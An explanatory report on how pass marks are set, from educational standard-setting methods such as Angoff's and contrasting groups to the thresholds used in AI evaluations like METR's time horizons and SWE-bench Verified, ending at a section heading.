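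Judges usually rate the questions at least twice. After the first round, the organizers ask a judge with one of the highest estimates and a judge with one of the lowest to explain their reasons, then let everyone revise their ratings. They don't press for agreement. In the ratings Cizek gives for 13 judges and ten questions, the judges' individual pass marks ranged from 57% to 82% in the first round and from 63% to 79% in the second. The average rose only slightly, from 72.6% to 73.8%. The range may have narrowed because the judges learned from one another, but one dominant member can produce the same effect.

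Between rounds, the organizers often show the panel what share of real candidates answered each question correctly and what share would pass under the panel's current mark. Some specialists object that this turns a judgment about what people should know into a comparison with what other people know. Zieky and Perie reply that judges always make that comparison. For example, nobody would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes, because everyone has some idea of how fast people can run. They argue that accurate data are better than each judge's guess. Under a compromise that Hofstee proposed in the 1980s, the judges state the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept, and the organizers look for a mark that falls within both sets of limits.

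### From recommendation to official mark

The panel only recommends a mark. A body with authority, such as a school board or a licensing agency, may change it before adopting it. That body might lower the mark because it would rather pass a marginal candidate than fail one, or because some people who meet the standard would otherwise fail through random variation in their scores.

The organizers record who the judges were, how they were trained, what data they saw, how they rated each question in each round, and why anyone changed the result afterwards. Zieky and Perie advise them to assume that someone will have to reconstruct and defend the study from these records long after the participants have forgotten it. After at least one round of real testing, officials check whether the failure rate is far from what they expected, whether outstanding students are scoring below the pass mark, and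 whether the benefits they listed at the start have appeared. If the harms outweigh the benefits, they should be willing to start over.

### Other ways to judge the questions

Nedelsky's method, from 1954, works only for multiple-choice questions. For each question, judges cross out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate would recognize as wrong, and assume that the candidate guesses among the rest. The expected score is 1/2 if two answers remain and 1/3 if three remain. The pass mark is the sum of these scores. A question's expected score can't fall between 1/2 and 1, and judges rarely give a 1. Cizek mentions this as a possible reason why Nedelsky's method often produces lower pass marks than other methods.

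Ebel's method takes longer. Judges first sort the questions into 12 groups by difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and relevance (from essential to questionable). For each group, they estimate what percentage of the questions a borderline candidate would get right and multiply that percentage by the number of questions. The pass mark is the sum of the results. This method lets judges expect more of candidates on essential questions. Critics ask why a test should include questions of questionable relevance.

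The Bookmark method became popular with American state testing programs after the mid-1990s. It requires results from earlier candidates, which the organizers use to arrange the questions from easiest to hardest. Each judge then places a bookmark at the first question that a borderline candidate would have less than a two-thirds chance of getting right, and statisticians use item response theory to convert that position into a score. The judges work quickly because they don't have to state a probability for every question. But the two-thirds threshold is a choice, and a different figure could lead to a different pass mark.

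All of these methods rely on judges to predict what an imaginary person would do. In 1993 a report for the US National Academy of Education called Angoff's method "fundamentally flawed" and recommended that NAEP stop using it, partly because judges may be unable to form a stable idea of the borderline candidate. Kampa, Wagner and Köller write in *The standard setting process* that other specialists rejected this criticism. Later comparisons mostly found that Angoff's method did at least as well as other methods.

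The dispute also led to an easier version of Angoff's method, in which judges say only whether a borderline candidate would get each question right. This loses information in the same way as any pass-fail cut. If a borderline candidate has a 55% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, the original method gives a pass mark of 55, but judges who answer "yes" to every question give a pass mark of 100. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which makes the distortion much smaller.

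### Judging finished work

Testers can also base the pass mark on judgments of real candidates or their work. In the borderline group method, judges pick the candidates they consider borderline, and the pass mark is the median of those candidates' test scores. The method is simple, but few candidates are truly borderline, and judges may put people they don't know well in that group.

In the contrasting groups method, judges sort candidates into qualified and unqualified without seeing their scores. The organizers then calculate the share of candidates at each score who are qualified. Suppose experienced accountants read several hundred old reconciliations and say whether they would file each one as it stands. They approve 20% of those that scored seven out of ten, 45% of those that scored eight, 70% of those that scored nine and 95% of those with full marks. The usual pass mark is the lowest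 score at which at least half are acceptable, which here is nine. The organizers can move it if they think wrongly passing a candidate is worse than wrongly failing one, or vice versa. Zieky and Perie think this method has the strongest theoretical basis and recommend it whenever judges can observe candidates' actual work. They suggest judging at least 100 candidates in each group.

The body of work method is a version of the contrasting groups method for essays and other extended answers. Judges read everything a candidate wrote and assign it to a level, again without seeing the score. They practise on five to eight sets of answers, then sort about 30 that cover the whole range of scores. If they all put sets scoring below 46 in the lower level and sets scoring above 60 in the higher one, but disagree about those in between, the cut score lies from 46 to 60. They then read another 20 to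 30 sets from that range to locate it more exactly.

Medical schools often use borderline regression for clinical skills examinations, in which students carry out a different task at each of several stations. An examiner scores the student on a checklist and also gives an overall rating, such as fail, borderline, pass, good or excellent. A statistician plots the checklist scores against the ratings and fits a straight line. The pass mark is the checklist score at which the line reaches "borderline".

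*A Comparison of the Checklist Scoring Systems, Global Rating Systems, and Borderline* (Elabd, Abdul-Kadir and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to 319 students and 11 stations at a medical school in Riyadh where the pass mark had always been 70%. The new marks ranged from 72.8% to 77.4%, depending on the station. Under the fixed mark, 11% of the students failed, and about 17% would have failed under the average of the new marks. The examiners had rated only 7.2% of the students as borderline or worse. The method probably failed more students than this because checklist scores and overall ratings agreed only loosely. When that happens, some students whom the examiner rated as good score below the average for borderline students, and so they fail. The same examiner gave both scores, so the checklist may have influenced the rating.

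Of these methods, contrasting groups and body of work would best suit long, open-ended work such as the reconciliation, because judges would read real workbooks. Judges could also use an extended form of Angoff's method, but they would have to predict the average score of an imagined borderline workbook on each criterion. Nedelsky's method would not work because the reconciliation has no answer options, and Ebel's and the Bookmark method need more questions than ten checks provide.

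The main obstacle is reading time. Each judge on a body of work panel reads 55 to 68 pieces of work to set one pass mark. At half an hour per workbook, ten judges would spend about 300 hours. If a reviewer already checks every workbook, borderline regression adds almost no work, because the reviewer only has to add an overall rating. A company could therefore collect the data for a pass mark during its normal reviews.

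### Are pass marks arbitrary?

Glass (1976) argued in *Standards and Criteria* that every method of setting a pass mark is either openly arbitrary or depends on arbitrary premises. The essay appeared in a journal in 1978 and started a short, intense dispute.

Requiring eight right answers out of ten means little until one knows which questions are on the test, because questions that measure the same narrow skill can differ in difficulty. Two items on a reading test both measured whether second-graders could recognize words spelled with "ir", but 56% picked out "firm" and 88% picked out "girl". Angoff's method partly addresses this problem, since judges who rate every question will set a lower mark for a harder test.

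The same judges can set very different pass marks when they use different methods. In a study by Andrews and Hecht, eight judges used two methods to set a pass mark for a 180-question professional examination. Ebel's method gave 69% and Nedelsky's gave 46%. Glass estimated that 7% of candidates would pass under the first mark and 63% under the second, assuming that the average candidate gets half the questions right. If the average were 70%, the pass rates would still differ widely, at about 53% and 97%.

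Glass also doubted that minimal competence exists. For any minimum typing speed set for secretaries, some secretary probably types more slowly and keeps the job. Toxicologists had already given up the similar idea of a minimal lethal dose, because no dose kills every animal while a slightly smaller one kills none. Glass proposed that schools judge only whether performance is rising or falling, though he admitted that someone would still have to decide how large a fall is too large. That could work for monitoring a school system, but it doesn't help an official deciding whether to license a pilot or a company deciding whether to file a workbook.

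Popham and Block replied that a pass mark can be arbitrary, in the sense that it depends on judgment, without being capricious, if the judges know the work, explain their reasons and look at data. Other critics argued that people have to make pass-fail decisions anyway and will make better ones with an imperfect mark than with none. Glass had already considered that argument and thought that having no standard could be safer than having an arbitrary one. His example was a Florida school district that adopted a new definition of intellectual disability without knowing how many pupils it would cover. So many pupils moved into regular classes that the district went back to the old definition after a chaotic first month.

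Popham and Block are right that judgment needn't be capricious, but Andrews and Hecht's judges worked carefully through two respectable methods and still got very different pass marks. Showing a panel the consequences of its mark helps, because judges who learn that only 7% of candidates would pass can ask whether they meant that. The Florida district could have avoided its trouble with the same check.

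### What makes a mark defensible

Testers increasingly gave up the idea that there is a true pass mark that a good enough panel would find. Cizek compares standard setting to due process in law. He defines standard setting as "the proper following of a prescribed, rational system of rules or procedures" that ends in a number. He accepts that proper procedure is necessary but not sufficient. A panel can follow all the rules and still recommend a foolish mark, just as a court can follow all the rules and still convict the wrong person.

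Kane, who distinguished the performance standard from the passing score, also asks the people who set a mark to give a validity argument, with reasons and evidence that the mark represents an appropriate standard for its purpose. Kampa and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds. Procedural evidence concerns whether the panel was well chosen and understood its task. Internal evidence concerns how consistent the ratings are. External evidence compares the results with other information about the candidates. Consequential evidence concerns whether the mark supports the uses people make of it.

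Kampa and colleagues applied this scheme to a science test that 3,641 German students took in their final year of school. Nine experts used versions of Angoff's method to set four cut scores. The education ministry wanted to use the resulting levels to describe students' strengths and weaknesses and to judge how well prepared they were for science degrees. The experts followed the procedure properly and their ratings were consistent, although they had little confidence in the cut scores. The levels fitted well with the science lessons students had taken, which supported the first use. They fitted poorly with whether students planned to study science or went on to do so, and the researchers advise against the second use. Their test of the second use is rough, since a student who is well prepared for physics may choose to study law. But the case shows that the same cut scores can be defensible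 for one purpose and not for another.

If no true pass mark exists, a mark is "defensible" when the people who set it can explain what standard it represents and how they arrived at it. They must also be able to show that people who score above it differ from those who score below it in a way that matters for the decision. An outsider can then challenge something specific, such as the choice of judges or the description of borderline work. The Riyadh medical school's fixed 70% would be hard to defend on these grounds, because it didn't depend on how difficult each station was.

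### Language models as Angoff judges

Panels are expensive and their members disagree, so researchers have begun to test language models as panelists. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, 2026) compared ten faculty judges with five models on a 120-question examination at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates. The faculty had two hours of training, and the models received slides explaining the method. Both groups saw the questions, the correct answers and the students' earlier grades. Each judge worked alone, without the usual discussion.

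| | Ten teachers | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass mark | 69.13% | 68.94% |
| Lowest and highest individual marks | 59.23% and 81.21% | 66.18% and 72.15% |
| Share of the variation in ratings due to some judges being stricter overall | 16.4% | 2.6% |
| Dependability of the average ratings (1 is perfect) | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Estimated error in the panel's pass mark | 2.33 points | 1.28 points |
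| Correlation with the share of students who answered each question correctly | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Kassab lowered both average marks by about 4.5 points to allow for measurement error and applied them to the 73 students who took the examination. The adjusted marks were 64.67% and 64.48%. Both require 78 correct answers on a 120-question test, so they necessarily passed the same 52 students. A norm-referenced method, which derives the mark from the scores of the best students, passed 47.

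The models' consistency is harder to interpret. They may have learned from similar data and share the same mistakes, so the five can't be treated as independent judges. Kassab ran each model only once, and the grades that both groups saw may have made their estimates more similar. The correlations with actual difficulty are also only rough evidence of accuracy, because actual difficulty reflects how all the students performed, while the judges were predicting how borderline students would do.

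The models also treated the borderline student differently. DeepSeek identified students whose grades were near the pass threshold, while MedGemma never described the student and worked from the difficulty of the questions. Their numbers were similar but didn't rest on a shared performance standard, so a university that relied on the models alone would struggle to explain what standard its pass mark represents. Kassab recommends using models to assist human judges, who would still make the final decision. For example, a teacher whose own mark is 81% might reconsider some estimates after learning that both the models and the rest of the panel average below 70%.

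## How do AI evaluations choose their pass marks?

AI evaluators usually borrow an existing pass mark, such as the score a skilled person reached on the same task, a customer's decision to accept the work, a medal in a competition or the pass mark of a human examination. This is much cheaper than convening a panel of judges to set one, which evaluators rarely do, but whoever set the borrowed mark may have had a different purpose from the evaluator's.

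### Human performance: METR's time horizon

The best-known measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, is the 50% time horizon, which comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long it takes the agent, which is usually much faster.

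Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six take a person a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Ninety-seven come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven come from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that each take an expert about eight hours. Professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and METR recorded every attempt as a success or a failure.

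The last step fits a curve to each agent's results:

p(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β measures how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%. The fitting procedure finds the *h* and β that best match the agent's record.

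In August 2025 METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in a LessWrong post. With natural logarithms, these imply a β of about 0.81, and the curve predicts success on 66% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 26% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. These rates are averages over very different tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

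### What counts as a successful attempt

Many of the tasks METR uses are scored only as success or failure. On others, a scoring program returns a number, such as how fast the agent's code runs, so METR needs a pass mark for each of them. For HCAST tasks, researchers set a target score by hand for the human participants, and agents have to reach the same target. RE-Bench participants had no target and did as well as they could in eight hours. The pass mark for those tasks is the average score of the human runs that lasted seven to nine hours.

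An Angoff panel would probably choose a lower mark than the RE-Bench average. The panel would estimate what a borderline expert could do, and about half of all experts typically score below the experts' average. The RE-Bench participants could also use AI tools, which may have raised the mark further. The HCAST targets were demanding too. METR kept only 286 of roughly 460 human attempts as successes, after removing failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

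Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of about an hour and a half for the human participants, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early on hard tasks. Still, it is a good reason not to take "a two-hour horizon" to mean "as good as a person working for two hours".

METR also fitted the same curve to the raw scores, without pass marks, so that a score of 0.5 counted as half a success. This raised the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from about one hour to nearly two. For example, if an agent scores 0.5 every time on a task with a human target of 0.8, its success rate is 0% under pass-fail scoring and 50% under continuous scoring.

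Kwa and colleagues prefer pass-fail scoring to continuous scoring because it is easier to average 0.5 on most tasks than to match human performance half the time. Longer tasks also have continuous scores more often, so using those scores would inflate results more as tasks get longer and make progress look faster than it is. They grant that continuous scoring captures more of what agents achieve on the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed only 4% of its attempts there, so its pass-fail results give almost no information about how far it got.

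This is a good reason, given what METR wants to measure. A horizon in human hours is only meaningful if "success" means a result that a person would also have counted as success, and reaching half of an arbitrary score doesn't mean that. METR could perhaps keep the human mark and use the scores to estimate how often an agent would reach it, as the augmented binary method does in cancer trials. But the scores would have to follow a reasonably regular distribution, which seems doubtful for many of these tasks.

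### 50% or 80%?

The 50% in the horizon is a second threshold, applied to the agent's success rate rather than to any one attempt. Kwa and colleagues also calculated 80% horizons, which were four to six times shorter but doubled about as fast, every 204 days compared with 207 for the 50% horizons. The two thresholds therefore give similar estimates of how fast AI is improving, but very different answers about which tasks to hand over to it.

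The two figures aren't fully independent evidence. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors points out that the curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit an agent's results on easy and hard tasks separately. An agent that improves at very hard tasks can therefore get a lower 80% horizon. The author also warns against delegating every task shorter than an agent's 50% horizon, because some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more.

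METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Extending the GPT-5 curve above would give about 29 seconds, but that is far beyond what the data can support. The same note estimates that a proper measurement would need about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would pass only 98%, so its measured 99% horizon would be zero. A company that wants to file reconciliations without reading them needs to know how agents perform at this level of reliability.

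### How good is the human yardstick?

METR's approach also depends on the human times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's later suite of 228 tasks. For 29% of them, METR had no usable human time and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian also dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Improving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

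*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between participants would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Comparisons between models are therefore much more robust than the absolute levels, as in *EverydayBench*, where changing the pass mark changed the pass rates but barely affected the ranking.

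By 2026 the suite was becoming too easy to measure the best agents reliably. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete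 doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

METR needed another kind of pass mark for some of its open-ended tasks because no program can score them. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers grade the designs. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Yet Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so a design can apparently clear the bar without being useful to them.

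### A customer's acceptance

An evaluator can ask whether the person who ordered the work would accept it, instead of setting a numerical pass mark. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, does this with 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Raters compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

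The raters agreed about 94% of the time, but two raters who each passed a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both fail nearly everything. When so little work comes close to passing, a high agreement rate can't show whether raters would treat borderline work alike. The raters also had no money at stake. A real client might be stricter, or might accept a flawed design to meet a deadline.

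Agents have improved a great deal since then, but an employer's standard is still hard for them to meet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where Hong works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

METR tried something similar on a small scale. Kwa and colleagues gave three models from 2024 a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The people who maintain the repository then scored each solution as they would a colleague's:

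| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Wrong, and needs a fundamental rewrite |
| 0.25 | Needs minor changes before anyone can merge it |
| 0.75 | Has small flaws, but can be merged |
| 1 | Can be merged as it stands |

This is a graded scale with a built-in pass mark. It has no 0.5, so a scorer who is unsure still has to decide whether the code can be merged. Maintainers' scores correlated at 88% to 91% with one another, compared with 50% to 60% for outside contractors scoring the same kind of work. The contractors were skilled programmers, but they didn't know the repository, and whether code is good enough to merge depends on what the rest of the code needs.

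The experiment also shows how much a human baseline depends on who does the task. One issue asked for simple comments in ten files. A maintainer finished in five minutes, a contractor took 93 minutes and scored 0.75, and the models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts. The maintainer's time suggests an easy task that the models should have managed, whereas the contractor's time makes their failure unsurprising.

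Developers' figures for their own staff's work support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with horizons estimated from benchmark results. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of this gap could come from messier tasks or from the conversion between benchmarks that Naam relies on, so it can't be attributed to stricter pass marks alone.

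### Competition ranks

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, bases its pass mark on the medals awarded by Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. An agent attempts 75 past competitions, and its main score is the percentage in which it would have won at least a bronze medal against the original entrants. At launch, the best agent reached that mark in about 17%.

Kaggle's medal rules depend on the number of teams. In a competition with fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% receive at least a bronze, but with 1,000 or more, only the top 10% do. An entry that beats 85% of the field would win a silver medal in a competition with 200 teams and nothing in one with 2,000. These rules are sensible for rewarding competitors, since a large field usually includes many casual entries. But a medal doesn't show whether a model's predictions are accurate enough for a company to use, because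 every entry may be good enough on some problems and none on others.

One advantage of using Kaggle medals is that a developer can't change the pass mark after seeing its own model's results, because Kaggle fixed the rules and the entrants submitted their work before anyone built the benchmark. But the comparison with the original entrants is only approximate. Kaggle keeps many of its final test sets secret, so OpenAI had to make new ones for those competitions from the public data.

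### Human examinations

In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Examination, which many US states use to license lawyers. Those states set their own pass marks, mostly between 260 and 270, and GPT-4 would have passed in all of them.

The model therefore answered these questions at least as well as many people the states license to practise law. If the questions weren't in its training data, it probably knows a good deal of law. A model that scored well below the pass mark would be a poor choice for legal work, because it would lack knowledge that the examiners consider essential.

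Passing a bar exam doesn't necessarily make a language model minimally competent as a lawyer. A licensing body chooses its pass mark for candidates who have usually finished law school, and it also checks their character. New doctors must also complete supervised clinical training. The exam only has to test what these other requirements don't cover. People who score well also tend to have abilities the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a client has left something out, because people who can recall that much law have generally spent years practising other skills too. A language model may have the recall without those skills.

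The method for setting the mark also assumes human candidates. When Angoff judges estimate that a borderline candidate has a 60% chance on a question, they are thinking of a person, and they can treat the total as a fair summary because people's strengths and weaknesses follow a familiar pattern. A model might reach the same total by answering the rarest questions correctly and missing some that every borderline candidate would get right, a profile the judges never considered. Kampa and colleagues showed with a German science test that a cut score can be defensible for one use and not for another, even with the same students. Applying a mark to a new kind of candidate is a bigger change and needs its own evidence, such as a comparison of the model's actual legal work with that of newly licensed lawyers.

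### Would these marks satisfy an educational tester?

Here is how each mark does on the educational testers' main requirements.

| Pass mark | Purpose | Who chose it | Borderline work examined? | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST target score | Comparing agents with professionals | METR's researchers | No such step described | Method, but few of the tasks |
| RE-Bench average | Comparing agents with professionals | Nobody directly; it follows from the human scores | No such step described | Method and descriptions of the tasks |
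| METR's merge scale | Deciding whether code is ready to use | METR's researchers, applied by maintainers | Yes, in effect, because the two middle scores describe it | Scale and average scores |
| Remote Labor Index | Estimating how much paid work agents can do | The benchmark's creators, applied by raters | Little came close at launch | Method and results |
| MLE-bench medals | Rewarding human competitors | Kaggle | No; only rank matters | Medal rules and leaderboards |
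| Licensing examination | Licensing people | A licensing body, usually with an expert panel | Yes, but for human candidates | Often detailed, but about people |

The AI evaluations are strongest on purpose and documentation. METR explains why it wants pass-fail results and what happens without them, whereas the Riyadh medical school could not have given a comparable explanation for its fixed 70% pass mark. The AI evaluations are weakest on borderline work. METR could examine this at modest cost by asking professionals which agents' attempts they would accept, without showing them the scores, from a set that fell just above and just below an HCAST target. If the professionals accepted both groups equally often, the target would be in the wrong place or the score would be measuring the wrong thing.

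An HCAST target that is somewhat too strict does little harm when measuring a trend over several years, as long as the target stays the same for every model. It could matter a lot when making a decision about a particular agent's work.

### A pass mark for the reconciliation agent

The company with the reconciliation agent can use the contrasting groups method to choose its pass mark. It first writes down what the pass mark is for, which is to decide which workbooks go into the company's records without anyone reading them. Accountants who can't see the scores then say which of 200 consecutive workbooks they would file. The numbers in this example are invented.

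| Checks passed | Would file | Would not file | Share they would file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 2 | 38 | 5% |
| 7 | 8 | 27 | 23% |
| 8 | 15 | 20 | 43% |
| 9 | 30 | 12 | 71% |
| 10 | 45 | 3 | 94% |

The usual rule of at least 50% again gives a mark of nine. The company can also count the mistakes each mark would cause: false passes, where a workbook the accountants would have held back goes into the records, and false fails, where someone has to check a good workbook unnecessarily.

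| Pass mark | False passes | False fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| 9 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| 10 | 3 | 55 | 58 |

A pass mark of nine causes the fewest mistakes, but it only makes sense if false passes and false fails are about equally bad. Raising the mark to ten avoids 12 false passes and adds 30 false fails, which is worthwhile if a false pass is more than 30/12, or 2.5, times as bad as a false fail. An accountant might spend half an hour checking a good workbook that failed, but could easily spend a day tracing an error that has been in the records for months. This company should therefore require a workbook to pass all ten checks, so the one with the list of receipts fails. If an accountant were going to look through every workbook anyway, false passes would do much less harm, and a mark of nine or even eight might be enough.

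The break-even point of 2.5 is uncertain because it rests on only 42 workbooks that passed nine checks. The true share of such workbooks that accountants would file could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 85%, which puts the break-even point between about 1.4 and 6. If the company's own estimate of the costs falls in that range, the accountants should read more workbooks that passed nine checks before the company settles on a pass mark.

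The company would also have to repeat the exercise whenever it changed the model behind the agent, and such changes are far more frequent than changes in the kind of student who takes an examination. Suppose a new model raises the share of acceptable workbooks from 50% to 80%, but the distribution of scores within the acceptable and unacceptable groups stays the same. The odds that a workbook with nine checks is acceptable rise from 30:12 to 120:12, or from 71% to 91%. The break-even point rises from 2.5 to 10, so a company that considers a false pass five times as bad as a false fail should now lower its mark from ten to nine.

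## Does passing the automated tests mean the work is done?

The company in the last example could choose a sensible pass mark because accountants had said which workbooks they would file. Coding benchmarks usually skip that step and count a task as complete if the agent's work passes every automated test. When METR asked developers who maintain the software to review work that had passed, the developers would have rejected roughly half of it.

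### How SWE-bench Verified decides that a bug is fixed

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a written report of a problem that a person has since fixed. The agent receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. Most of the fixes are small. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that an experienced engineer could make about 90% of them in under an hour.

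The evaluator then applies the patch and runs unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of the software's behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of these tests. The bug tests fail on the original code and pass after the human fix, so they should show whether the patch solves the problem. The regression tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they should show whether the patch has broken anything else. The agent doesn't see the tests, and it fails the task if its patch fails any of them.

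Automated tests can produce false passes because they may not cover everything that matters, and false fails because they may depend on details of the one fix they were written for. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWEPatchTest* that either error is still possible when the tests have been checked to fail on the faulty code and pass on the human fix.

### Would the maintainers accept the work?

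In March 2026 METR published a study of the false passes. It recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into a project, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. These are three of the 12 projects and supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Nearly all of these patches had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches and didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each one. For each patch, the maintainers decided whether to accept it or request changes, and rated its progress towards being mergeable from 0 to 100%.

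The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treated this as the best result anyone could expect from the review and divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. The merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score after this adjustment and 34.9 points below it before. These gaps imply that the tests passed about 58% of the agents' attempts, while the maintainers would have merged about 23%.

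The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether the project has unusually high standards or the reviewer does.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about eight minutes when graded by the maintainers. These figures are rough, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and the curve has to extend beyond them. Still, changing the grader changed the horizon about sixfold, a far larger effect than that of the errors in human task times that ErnestScribbler examined.

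The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the reported problem or had bugs. Others solved it but broke something else. Many worked but were badly written, for example long-winded or out of line with the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. The merge rate hardly improved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many attempts that would have failed the tests with the earlier model now fell short only on code quality.

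METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments, and better prompting might fix many of the problems. The maintainers also couldn't run the project's usual automated checks during the review, and they may have recognized some of the human patches. But METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the agents' patches look better. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so the size of the gap may well have changed.

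### Why did maintainers reject human work that others had merged?

All 47 human patches had been merged into the software, yet the maintainers would have sent back about 15 of them. They rated the patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher.

If the accepted patches all received ratings close to 100%, the rejected ones averaged a little under 70%, and about half of them were rated 80% or more. The reviewers' verdicts differed from their predecessors' on a third of the patches, but the ratings suggest that about half of those disagreements were over finishing touches. A maintainer who wants one more small change and one who would accept the patch without it have nearly the same opinion of the patch but give opposite verdicts.

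I don't think chance or taste explains all of the 32%, though. Half of the benchmark's tasks date from 2020 or earlier, and projects may have raised their standards since then. The rejected patches rated below 80% probably had faults that a reviewer today would take seriously.

Maintainers reject much human work over small things, so they may have done the same to the agents' work. To check this, METR counted a patch as passing if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, even if they had asked for changes. METR describes the results as very similar to those under the original pass mark. The table shows the rates for patches that had passed the automated tests. The agents' figures are calculated from METR's published averages.

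| | Maintainer would merge it | Maintainer rates it about 80% of the way or more |
|---|---|---|
| Human patches | 68% | 85% |
| Agents' patches | about 40% | about 60% |

More human and agent patches meet the looser mark, so the gap between them narrows only slightly, from about 28 percentage points to about 25. Some of the agents' rejected patches were therefore near misses, but about 40% of the agents' patches fell short of even the looser mark after passing every test. This isn't a fair comparison of people and models, because the human patches had already been reviewed and revised.

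### Harder tasks

METR had found a starker result in August 2025. For its *Research Update*, METR gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. On average, the tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours, and the human solutions changed over 500 lines of code, compared with about 17 in the March study.

The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches for faults in the core function, the agent's own tests, the documentation, the formatting and the general quality of the code. A patch counted as complete only if it had none of these faults. None of the 15 qualified, including the four that had passed the human-written tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong.

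METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each patch mergeable. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 patches. For the four that had passed the tests, it was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original work took. METR calls these estimates very rough, and they weren't made by the projects' maintainers. But a manager deciding whether to use the agent would learn more from them than from a score of 0 out of 15.

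The two projects are also unusually strict about documentation and testing, so a company writing a small internal tool might have accepted some of the same patches.

### When tests fail valid work

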